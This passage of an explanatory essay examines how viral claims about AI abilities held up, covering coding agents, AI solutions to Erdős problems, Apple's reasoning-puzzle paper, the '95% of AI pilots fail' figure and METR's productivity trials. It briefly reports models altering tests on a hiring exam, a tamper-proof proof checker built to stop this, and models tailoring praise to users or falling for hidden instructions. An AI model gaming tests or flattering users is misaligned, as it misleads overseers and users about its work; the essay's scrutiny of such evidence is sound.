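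Coding agents have improved a great deal since then. In October 2026 Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainers would accept them. In Anthropic's November comparison, its own Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 49.1%. Devin had no successes in nine attempts at this kind of work in Answer.AI's test, though the tasks were different, so the comparison is rough. Anthropic, which has Cognition as a customer, lists Goldman Sachs, Mercedes-Benz and the US Army among the organisations using Cognition's agents.

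Cognition was early in claiming that an agent could complete software tasks. The Upwork claim was misleading regardless of what came later, because the customer in the video never got the requested instructions.

### Cursor's web browser

Answer.AI's team went back to tools that keep the developer in charge, such as Cursor, an AI code editor. In January 2026 Michael Truell, chief executive of the company behind Cursor, wrote on X that a swarm of AI agents, running for a week without human intervention, had built a web browser that "kind of works". The post got more than six million views, according to *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

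Cursor's blog post, by the engineer Wilson Lin, was mostly about how to coordinate the agents. According to *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026), planner agents divided the project into tasks, worker agents carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was finished. Hundreds of agents ran at once and wrote more than a million lines of code.

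The code was public, so other programmers tried to build it into a working program. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, a critique published on 16 January 2026, reported that these attempts failed. Cursor had given no build instructions, no version known to work and no demonstration that others could reproduce. BestHub's *Can AI Agents Really Build a Functional Web Browser?*, which repeats the findings, reports that one build stopped with 34 errors and that none of the last 100 saved versions compiled cleanly.

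The public version was broken, but the browser, called FastRender, may still have run on Cursor's machines. By 23 January the programmer Simon Willison had tried it and published screenshots. He had also interviewed Lin for 47 minutes, as he describes in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026). Truell's "kind of works" was a fairly modest description, but people who read it on the first day couldn't confirm even that.

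Four days later Willison wrote about another browser, which one engineer had built with one agent in three days. It had 20,000 lines of code, about a fiftieth of what Cursor's agents had written, and displayed web pages well enough for Willison to call it a "very solid basic renderer". He had expected such a project to need a large team of agents. The project supports the claim that AI could build a simple browser in January 2026, but not that it could do so without people, since an engineer directed the agent throughout.

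Cursor's claim was premature by days. It was misleading because Cursor announced a browser but published code that didn't compile. FrontierCode's standard is much higher than compiling, and late-2026 agents meet it on about half of the tasks at best, so code written by agents still needs to be checked.

### Recordings, prompts and access

Google's case shows that publishing the prompts isn't enough if few viewers see them. The blog post containing them was online from the first day, but viewers had to click "more" to reach it. TechCrunch suggests that nobody would have minded if the video had opened by calling itself a "stylized representation" of interactions that researchers had tested. The 2024 settlement similarly kept the video and the explanation together. Kelley Drye advises companies to make sure demonstrations match real performance and, at a minimum, to clearly disclose any important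 edits.

An uncut recording with a visible clock would have shown how fast Gemini and Devin worked in their demo videos. Few people want to watch an agent work for six hours, so a company can publish a short version and link to the full one. It can also state how many attempts it made, since an uncut recording of a success doesn't show that.

For Devin, Cognition could have shown the whole job posting and asked the customer whether the result was acceptable. For a week-long project like Cursor's, the useful record is the code's history, along with a version that builds and instructions for building it. The January critique's standard was only a browser that compiles and loads a basic HTML file, which Cursor could have checked before Truell posted.

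How long a claim stood depended mostly on whether outsiders could examine the product. The critique of Cursor's 14 January blog post came two days later because anyone could download the code. Brown's critique of Devin relied on the Upwork video and came a month after the launch. Answer.AI could not run its trial until Devin went on sale. Claims about a closed product go uncorrected for longer, which gives the company a reason not to adopt any of these practices.

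Showing a failure doesn't have to ruin a demonstration. In a 2024 conference talk summarised by AI Engineer, Wu had Devin build a game in which players match the speakers' names to their photographs. The first version left the names on the photographs, which gave away the answers. Wu showed it anyway and said the instructions might not have been precise enough.

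## GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

Mathematical claims should be easier to check than product videos, because a trained reader can verify a proof step by step, and for many proofs a computer now can too. It is harder to establish whether a proof is new, and a claim that OpenAI staff made in October 2025 turned out to be wrong on that point.

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions and offered cash for solutions to some, from $10 to thousands of dollars. Thomas Bloom, an English mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting the questions on a website in 2023. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), Bloom half expected that nobody else would use it.

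The site marks each problem as open or solved. In practice, "open" meant roughly that at least one professional mathematician had looked online for a published solution without finding one, so a solution could still exist in the literature. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the site went from open to solved, and some of the proofs were already years old.

### The claim and Bloom's answer

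Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, posted on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". He also claimed progress on another eleven and said the problems had been open for decades. The Decoder reports that other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.

GPT-5 had found papers in which other people had already solved the problems. Bloom replied right away, calling the announcement "a dramatic misinterpretation" and explaining that "open" on the site means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution.

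The trouble started with the word "found". Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who knew what the model had contributed, also wrote that it had "found solutions". The phrase was defensible because it can mean either working out a solution or coming across one in the literature. Once Weil combined it with "previously unsolved", only the first meaning was possible, and the claim became false. A small change in wording also made the medical exam claim false, when "near the passing threshold" became "passes".

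Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing", and Yann LeCun of Meta mocked OpenAI for falling for its own hype. Both had good reason to spread the correction, and working for competitors gave them another motive. OpenAI's researchers deleted most of the posts and admitted the mistake.

This check was quick compared with that of GPT-4's bar exam percentile, which Martínez took about two months to trace and OpenAI never withdrew. Nobody had to rerun anything, because Bloom had compiled the list, knew what its labels meant, and saw the posts.

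The true part of the story got less attention. GPT-5 had found ten solutions that the site's own curator had missed. That is useful, because Erdős wrote more than a thousand papers and solutions to his problems are scattered through decades of journals, often in different terminology. In October 2025, Terence Tao of UCLA, probably the best-known living mathematician, thought AI's most immediate use in mathematics was speeding up work like literature searches, more than solving the hardest open problems. That view was sensible given the evidence then, but it was out of date by the following summer.

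### The first new proofs

Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price, who had left college without a degree, spent December 2025 giving GPT-5.2 batches of Erdős problems. They noticed that the model made no progress if they told it a problem was unsolved, so they wrote prompts that made the problems sound easier than they were. The wording seems to have determined whether the model made a serious attempt at all, whereas changing the prompt moved GPT-4's bar exam score by only a few points.

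Early on Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333, saying that to the best of the pair's knowledge, no language model had previously solved an open Erdős problem on its own. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled 333 in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the error, said it was the second time this had happened, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more thoroughly. The mistake resembles Weil's, but Barreto had hedged the claim and posted the proof where the people best able to check it would see it.

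On 4 January 2026 they had a solution to Problem 728, about when certain numbers divide others, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. Barreto used Aristotle, a tool from the startup Harmonic, to confirm that the logic held. Weil's claim about GPT-5 was false, but about three months after he made it, a language model had solved an open Erdős problem.

The companies then tested their models on the problems in bulk, which gives some idea of the success rate. In January a team led by Google DeepMind used its Gemini model on 700 problems that the site listed as open. It solved four, or about 0.6%, and found that nine more, like OpenAI's ten, already had forgotten solutions.

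In May another DeepMind team announced that its best agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, at a few hundred dollars each. That 2.5% success rate is generous. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) note in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the 353 were formal statements, some of them parts or variants of a single problem. The nine successes cover seven problems. The agent settled four cleanly, and whether it settled a fifth depends on the meaning of "density". The other two are still open, because the agent resolved only some of their parts or a variant.

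The hobbyists produced most of the new results in these months, using models available to anyone, which surprised Bloom. They also produced a great deal of unreadable material. Bloom complained to Quanta about papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human had read or ever would, for which an AI had written the proof, checked it and written the text. Price acknowledged not knowing enough mathematics to verify the solutions and relied on Barreto to find mathematicians willing to do it. An expert can need days to check a claim of this kind, which costs a few dollars to generate.

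### The unit distance problem and after

In 1946 Erdős conjectured that, however points are arranged in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Most mathematicians believed it. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found arrangements with more such pairs than the conjecture allows. The construction relies on algebraic number theory, which nobody had successfully used on this problem before.

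OpenAI was apparently more careful than it had been in October. It published the proof together with a companion paper in which nine leading mathematicians assessed its correctness and importance. One of them was Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician who won the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics. Gowers wrote that if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal, he "would have recommended acceptance without any hesitation". Human mathematicians improved on the result within weeks. Four of them, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

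Larger results soon followed. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample in three dimensions to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous question about when a polynomial map can be reversed, and credited Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with finding it. On 1 August OpenAI announced ten results by a model called Astra, three of them on Erdős problems. On 8 September the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, generally considered the hardest in mathematics. On 6 October it released more than 700 papers.

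A new claim about AI's limits also emerged. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* points out that a counterexample is a single object, which a machine can find by repeated guessing, while a proof has to cover every case. Several of the famous results are counterexamples, but Gowers, whose blog post the article discusses, also wrote in that post that language models "can find proofs of difficult statements as well". Tests by Adamczewski and Bloom support Gowers. Their strongest model found five solutions, including those from attempts outside the official benchmark run, and three were proofs.

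### What an announcement leaves out

By the summer of 2026, nobody serious doubted that AI could solve open problems, but it was unclear how often, at what price, and with how much help. In a lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao said that most of the evidence had not come from controlled conditions, and he named four flaws in it. Adamczewski and Bloom describe these flaws and add a fifth.

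1. Companies announce their successes and not their failures. If nobody knows how many problems a model attempted, nobody can work out its success rate.
2. They often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much computing they paid for.
3. It is unclear how much mathematicians helped. The people running these projects tend to know a lot of mathematics, and they haven't published their prompts, so their own insight may have steered the model.
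4. Part of a solution may already have been in the literature, and so in the training data. This is contamination again, but in research it comes in degrees. GPT-5's ten solutions in October 2025 are the extreme case. At the other end, a proof that recombines known techniques in a new way is ordinary, legitimate mathematics, and it can be hard to tell where a given solution falls.
5. Nobody tests different models on the same problems, so it isn't clear when models became able to do this or which of them are better at it.

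The same complaints would apply to Cognition's Upwork video, which showed one job and didn't include the number of attempts. A finished mathematical proof is at least real, and anyone can use it whatever the company left out, but the missing information matters for judging the model.

*FrontierMath Erdős* is an attempt to supply it. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, wrote the paper with Bloom, who had corrected Weil. Bloom had earlier criticised people for using the website to measure AI progress, because its problems vary so much. Many of those that AI had solved were obscure, forgotten until the site listed them, and needed only small changes to well-known methods. For the benchmark, Bloom went through the 652 problems still open in August 2026 and picked the most interesting and apparently most difficult. A human solution to any of them had to be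 worth a paper in a high-level journal. He chose 65 problems, split into 68 conjectures. Seven concern Sidon sets, a favourite topic of both Erdős and Bloom, and Bloom readily admits that the selection reflects his own taste.

Open problems have no answer key, so Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The model must prove or disprove each conjecture as stated in Lean. A separate program that the model can't tamper with then checks that the proof is valid and addresses exactly the statement given. This guards against the kind of cheating found on the first day of Anthropic's public hiring exam, where models had altered the tests. The computer can't check whether a Lean statement matches what Erdős meant, so Bloom had to choose the best existing translation of each problem or review a new one.

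Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access or human help, but it can consult 476,000 mathematics papers stored offline.

Five models took the test. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures. Two earlier OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two Anthropic models (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) resolved none.

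Astra would have scored three if Adamczewski and Bloom hadn't thrown out a solution for going over budget. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom's software used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half as high. This gave Astra nearly twice the intended budget. When the two recalculated every cost at the real prices, the rejected solution came to $405.

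That solution was to Problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931, at the age of 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection adds up to a different total, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. In a set of *n* numbers made by doubling, the largest is half of 2ⁿ. Erdős asked whether the largest number in any such set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction had brought the fraction down to about 22%. Astra proved that it can be as small as one likes, so the answer is no.

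### What more money bought

Adamczewski and Bloom also gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and varied settings. They don't count these towards the score, but they are probably the most informative part of the paper because they include the failures. Across all its attempts, Astra solved five conjectures.

| Problem | Result | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
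| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Someone who reported only the best run could truthfully say that AI had settled an open Erdős problem for $47. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 per problem solved. The single-attempt benchmark run cost about $20,000 and solved two problems, or about $10,000 each. All three costs per problem are correct for the same model, which is why Tao's first two complaints matter.

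Luck played little part in the two official successes, since Astra solved those problems on every attempt. It matters more for problems 548 and 571. If the true chance of solving each is about one in three, a single attempt will fail about two times in three. Some problems were out of reach. Adamczewski and Bloom completed 172 attempts on 56 of the others, two to five on each, and none succeeded.

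The scores may understate how much mathematics the models can do. A model can have a correct argument and still reach its spending limit while translating it into Lean, especially if the argument relies on standard theorems that are not yet in Lean's library.

By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page that tracks the benchmark, listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release. Bloom, who chose the 68 in August for their difficulty, estimates that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before then. Only solutions from Epoch AI's own benchmark runs, such as Astra's two, count towards a model's score, so the proofs in OpenAI's release do not. But the published proofs will end up in the training data of later models, so comparing those models fairly will mean dropping all 17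 solved problems, which leaves 51.

A project called First Proof deals with contamination differently, by using problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but never published, so each has an answer that no model can have read. First Proof (2026) gave ten such problems to five AI systems in early October, with 24 hours each and no human input. Thirty expert reviewers graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. ProofCouncil, a harness built on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine for $1,888, and Astra on its own solved seven for $36. A system built on Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, cost about $2,000 and solved none.

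The two tests measure different things, so scores of nine out of ten and two out of 68 are compatible. The First Proof problems all had known solutions of at most 12 pages, while specialists have failed for decades to solve many of Bloom's problems.

### Credit, method and incentives

Bloom objected that Weil's post was untrue. A year later, mathematicians who accepted that AI was solving major problems objected to companies' methods and motives.

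The first organised statement was the Leiden Declaration, published at the start of June 2026, shortly after the unit distance result. It grew out of a meeting of about 60 researchers and policymakers in the Netherlands in autumn 2025. The declaration calls for researchers to disclose their use of AI, for journals to peer-review every paper, and for public funding and legal help so that universities can keep up with companies. *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (Sloman, 2026) describes editors receiving more AI proofs than they can vet and models repeating people's ideas without credit. Secrecy was another grievance. DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three difficult competition problems, but the methods took more than a year to appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

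The second statement came on 11 September, three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement. Twenty-five Fields Medallists signed it, including Tao, who posted the text as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). The signatories state that language models can now solve major outstanding problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They argue that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign that someone had new ideas, which talks, simplifications and textbooks then gradually spread until an ordinary student could learn them. If companies produce solutions faster than people can digest them, and rush to announce them without citing earlier work, mathematics could gain answers but lose the ideas that made the problems worth solving.

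Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar objection to professional exams. The difference here is that the conjecture really is solved.

Tao's signature got special attention. He had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video only a few months before, and now wrote about it with regret and said the situation had become much worse (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*). By 16 September more than 7,200 people had signed.

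*Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026) agrees that mathematics is in a crisis and includes a story that supports the letter. At about 11, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and failed, but learned much more about difference sequences than lessons alone would have taught. Gowers disagrees with the letter's "proxy" sentence. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps, while others mainly want understanding and use problems to get it. Most are somewhere in between. Gowers thinks the letter tells a large part of the profession, Gowers included, that their temperament is wrong, and worries about a bitter split.

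Gowers also disclosed that he had early access to some of OpenAI's models and has never taken money from the company. The Cambridge group he leads was trying to get computers to prove theorems by studying how people do it, and it lost one of its main reasons for existing when language models began proving theorems without that approach.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, rejected the letter more thoroughly. In a reply in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Nguyen grants that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that the standard for understanding keeps shifting. Mathematicians have already accepted computer-assisted proofs and a classification of finite simple groups that runs to thousands of pages and that no single person can fully take in. They routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood.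 Finding longitude was once a great scientific problem with prizes attached, and nobody regrets that GPS now does it. Nguyen thinks that if a celebrated problem turns out to be easy for AI, that is itself a discovery.

The longitude comparison is a good answer to anyone who only wants the result. It does little to address the signatories' worry about students, who learn by struggling with problems, and the reply doesn't mention attribution. Nguyen also works for one of the companies the signatories complain about.

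In the second response on the same page, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU Munich, argues that it was naïve to expect companies to share mathematicians' goals. But universities and journals have spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they produce, so Doğan argues that they are in a weak position to blame a machine for being good at producing them. Doğan thinks 25 Fields Medallists wasted a chance to demand that this system change.

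OpenAI responded to part of this. For the October release it took advice from an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, whose members include Gowers and Martin Hairer, one of the declaration's signatories. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that OpenAI published the number of problems it had attempted, estimates of the computing used, Lean versions of many proofs, and ten summaries of the model's reasoning. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. These disclosures partly answer Tao's complaints about failures and costs. But ten summaries for more than 700 papers give little information about human help, and outsiders couldn't compare the model with others because it was still internal.

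The papers themselves were poorly received. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it* (Calegari, 2026), the number theorist Frank Calegari calls the release a watershed, but says the papers are "atrociously written", break the field's rules on attribution and, in some cases, are wrong. A week later, First Proof's reviewers found a similar weakness in GPT-6 Astra, judging the citations adequate in only four of its ten solutions, though ProofCouncil's extra rounds of work raised that to seven. That was still substantially better than earlier models had done.

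Some people who worked on Erdős problems for years have moved on. Noga Alon of Princeton, who solved a few dozen of them, has stopped trying because there is "no point anymore". Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company and is one of the site's most active contributors, still enjoys working on them, and now simplifies and generalises what the models produce. Calegari doesn't think number theory is finished. The October papers barely touched the central questions of the Langlands program, a large set of conjectures linking number theory to other fields, and Calegari argues that even solving all of it would not finish the subject, just as the periodic table did not finish chemistry. Calegari thinks mathematicians can't do much about how trillion-dollar companies behave, but they do control whom they hire, what they publish and how they train students.

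## Viral claims that AI had failed

In June 2025, four months before OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, Apple researchers reported in a paper that the newest kind of language model suffers a "complete accuracy collapse" once problems get hard enough. Claims that AI has failed go through the same stages as claims that it has succeeded, but they are harder to settle. One verified success is enough to refute the claim that AI can't do something, but many failures may only mean that the testers chose a weak model or bad questions.

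### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. They doubted that mathematics benchmarks could show how well these models reason, because the questions may be in the training data. People did better on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest, than on the 2024 one, but models did worse, which could mean the models had seen the older questions in training.

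The researchers therefore switched to four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces.

| Puzzle | Task | Where reasoning models were failing |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third, one disk at a time and never a larger disk on a smaller one | About 8 disks (255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap a row of red checkers with a row of blue ones by sliding and jumping, never moving backwards | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
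| River Crossing | Get actors and their agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of lettered blocks into a given order | About 30 blocks |

The models had to write out every move. A program then played the moves in order, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. The main tests compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with versions of the same models that skip the long reasoning. The tests also included OpenAI's o3-mini.

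On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary versions of the models did as well as the reasoning versions or better. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both scored close to zero beyond a certain size. As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote longer chains of steps. Near the size where their scores collapsed, they wrote shorter ones, even though they had plenty of room to write more. Putting the solution method in the prompt made almost no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Many people shared the paper as proof that these models don't reason at all.

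### The objections, and a flawed rebuttal

The first objection concerns output length. Apple limited the models' output to 64,000 tokens, which are short chunks of text, and each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about ten. A tower of 12 disks needs 4,095 moves, or about 41,000 tokens, but one of 13 disks needs about 82,000, which exceeds the limit. Apple tested towers taller than 12 disks, and failures on those are no evidence about reasoning.

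The second objection is that some of Apple's river puzzles had no solution. In the larger puzzles, the boat held three people however many pairs had to cross. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the rule that a boat holding *k* people, where *k* is three or less, can get at most 2*k* − 1 pairs across, so the limit for a boat of three is five pairs. Every puzzle with six or more pairs was therefore impossible, and the models scored zero on all of them. The MIT coursework test also included questions that nobody could answer, but GPT-4 got full marks on them.

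Apple's revised paper drops Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues write only that six pairs make the river problem "less suitable for evaluating planning capabilities", without stating that the puzzles had no solution.

The best-known rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 10 June 2025), made both objections and argued that the collapse came from the design of the experiment. It quoted a model that had cut a Hanoi answer short "to avoid making this too long". But the rebuttal had serious problems of its own.

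- The first version assumed that a model writes out the whole list of moves again at every step. The length then grows with the square of the number of moves, and a 64,000-token limit cuts the model off at six or seven disks, close to where Apple saw the collapse. Models don't write that way. With the corrected assumption the limit is 12 or 13 disks, and the neat match disappears. Lawsen adopted the mistaken assumption on the advice of a human reader.
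- Lawsen asked models for a short program that solves 15 disks, instead of the moves, and reported very high accuracy. Lawsen admits to running too few trials for reliable statistics. The rebuttal describes these as the same models Apple used, but only one of the four, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was in Apple's study. The program is also a textbook exercise, so writing it is weak evidence of reasoning.
- The reference to Apple's paper carries the identification number of a different paper, the one that introduced DeepSeek-R1.

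Claude Opus, another Anthropic model, did most of the writing, as Lawsen openly states.

Much of Apple's result survives both objections. Eight disks take 255 moves, which is about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's estimate, or 4% of the limit. Lawsen concedes in the revised version that the collapse came well before the limits and suggests that the models chose to stop early. That could explain short answers, but Apple found that the first error in an eight-disk solution typically came around move 40 or 50. The river puzzle with three pairs has a solution in 11 moves, and the models mostly failed that too. Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether randomness in a model's choice of words caused the collapse. With the randomness turned off, DeepSeek-R1 collapsed slightly earlier, at eight disks instead of nine.

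The claim that these failures were "fundamental" has held up much less well. Claude could make more than 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, yet it went wrong by about the fourth move of a river crossing puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues think river puzzles may be rarer on the web, which would be a gap in the training data that the next model might not share. Their finding that instructions didn't help is also weaker than it looks. They supplied a step-by-step procedure for the Tower of Hanoi, but their "algorithm" for Checker Jumping tells the model to try moves and back up when it gets stuck, so the model still has to search for the solution.

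By autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra was proving open problems in Lean, which rejects a proof if any step is invalid. These proofs are hard to reconcile with a fundamental barrier to long, exact reasoning, although a model working in Lean can run the checker and fix its mistakes, while the models Apple tested got no feedback.

### "95% of AI pilots fail"

In August 2025, a claim spread that 95% of companies' AI pilots (small trials before a full launch) fail. It came from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from Project NANDA at the MIT Media Lab that was labelled "preliminary findings".

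Between January and June 2025, the researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. Fortune (2025), whose story on 18 August brought the figure to a wide audience, instead reported 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. Virtualization Review (2025) reported the smaller numbers, 52 and 153, the next day.

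The remaining 5% changes meaning from one account to the next.

| Account | What the 5% did |
|---|---|
| Fortune, 18 August | AI pilot programs that achieved "rapid revenue acceleration" |
| The report, in a sentence quoted by the trade press | "Integrated AI pilots" that were extracting millions in value |
| The trade press's own summary | Businesses that had seen any measurable return |
| The report's adoption figures | Organisations that had put a specialised business AI tool into regular use |

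The definitions in the second and third rows come from neighbouring paragraphs of Redmond Channel Partner's *MIT Finds Only 1 in 20 AI Investments Translate into ROI* (2025). A pilot that saves a company $200,000 a year is a success by the third definition but a failure by the second.

The adoption figures contradict the slogan most directly. According to Rossman Partners' *State of AI Report by MIT*, 60% of organisations had evaluated specialised business tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had one in production. If those are all shares of the same organisations, a quarter of those that ran a pilot went on to use the tool. The other 80% never ran a pilot, so they can't be counted as failures. General chatbots such as ChatGPT did better. More than 80% of organisations had piloted them and about 40%, roughly half as many, had deployed them.

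These numbers are imprecise. Five percent of 52 organisations is two or three. Even if the 52 were a random sample, which they weren't, three successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 16%. "No measurable impact" on profit and loss probably also covers companies that hadn't measured anything, or whose pilots were only a few months old. There is also no comparison group, and many ordinary software projects might look just as bad after six months.

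The slogan also left out the findings on workers' own use of chatbots. Fortune reported on 19 August that workers at more than 90% of the companies were using personal chatbot accounts for daily tasks, often without permission, while only 40% of companies had official subscriptions. These findings suggest that people found the technology useful even though official projects often achieved little. Some investors nevertheless took the 95% figure to mean that AI itself had failed.

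Challapally and colleagues blamed the way companies use AI more than the quality of the models, and argued for systems that adapt and learn. Project NANDA develops infrastructure for AI agents that learn and work together, so it stood to benefit from that diagnosis. This doesn't make the diagnosis wrong, but probably few of the people who repeated the slogan knew about the conflict of interest.

### Programmers who were slower with AI

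The third claim rests on much better evidence. In July 2025 METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues), a randomised trial. Sixteen programmers listed real tasks, averaging about two hours each, from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. METR paid them $150 an hour, and they completed 246 tasks between February and June 2025. When they could use AI, they mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

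Earlier studies had often counted lines of code or finished pieces of work, which AI can inflate without anyone getting more done. Becker and colleagues defined each task before randomly deciding whether AI could be used on it, then measured how long the task took, so padding the code or splitting up a task would not make AI look more productive.

Before the trial, the programmers predicted that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%, but the measured time was 19% longer with AI than without it. Given a description of the trial, economics experts had predicted a 39% cut and machine learning experts a 38% cut.

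The average slowdown was 19%, with a confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 2% to 39%. The gap between belief and measurement is better supported than the size of the slowdown, since even a 2% slowdown is far from the believed 20% speed-up.

Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. They wrote that many of the five were specific to the setting, where experts worked on huge, familiar projects with strict quality standards. They warned in the introduction that the results "do *not* imply" that AI is useless in many other realistic settings, or that future models won't speed up the same programmers on the same projects.

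Most of that detail dropped out as the result spread. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026) describes it as the finding that developers using AI tools were 20% slower, and adds that it was "all over the place". The number is right, but the description leaves out that the study covered sixteen people working on large projects they already knew well, with tools from early 2025.

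### The 2026 follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In February 2026 it announced that the data were unreliable, though METR (2026) still gives the raw results.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 programmers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
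| Second trial, 47 new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new confidence intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect. The bigger problem was that programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did told METR that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Another compared programming without AI to "trying to get across the city walking". METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruiting harder. Programmers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

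The missing people and tasks are mostly the ones where AI should help most, so METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than the table shows. It thinks programmers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), puts the speed-up at 5% to 25%, depending on the tasks and programmers. The top of that range relies on assumptions the analyst chose to favour AI.

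Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, complained of posts wrongly presenting the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, also misreported the follow-up, stating that it left the original group's estimate "essentially unchanged" when the estimate had gone from 19% slower to 18% faster.

Faster individual work may not make a team faster. *Vibe Coding* also describes data that the software company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual gains had persisted, but code review time and bugs per developer had grown several times faster than the gains.

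### Fifty findings, tested again

Apple's paper and METR's trial were each about a few models from the first half of 2025. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) checked how such findings age in general. It repeated the original tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models, using 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026.

For each finding, they fitted a trend line and used it to estimate how much of the original effect remained on 30 September 2026. A value of 1 means the effect is as strong as in the original paper, and 0 means it is gone. They call a finding expired if a fifth or less of the effect remains.

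| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, inventing citations, dropping a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Social biases, inventing names of software packages, falling for hidden instructions |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgments |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Favouring their own output when grading, tailoring praise to the user's preferences, picking "random" numbers unevenly |

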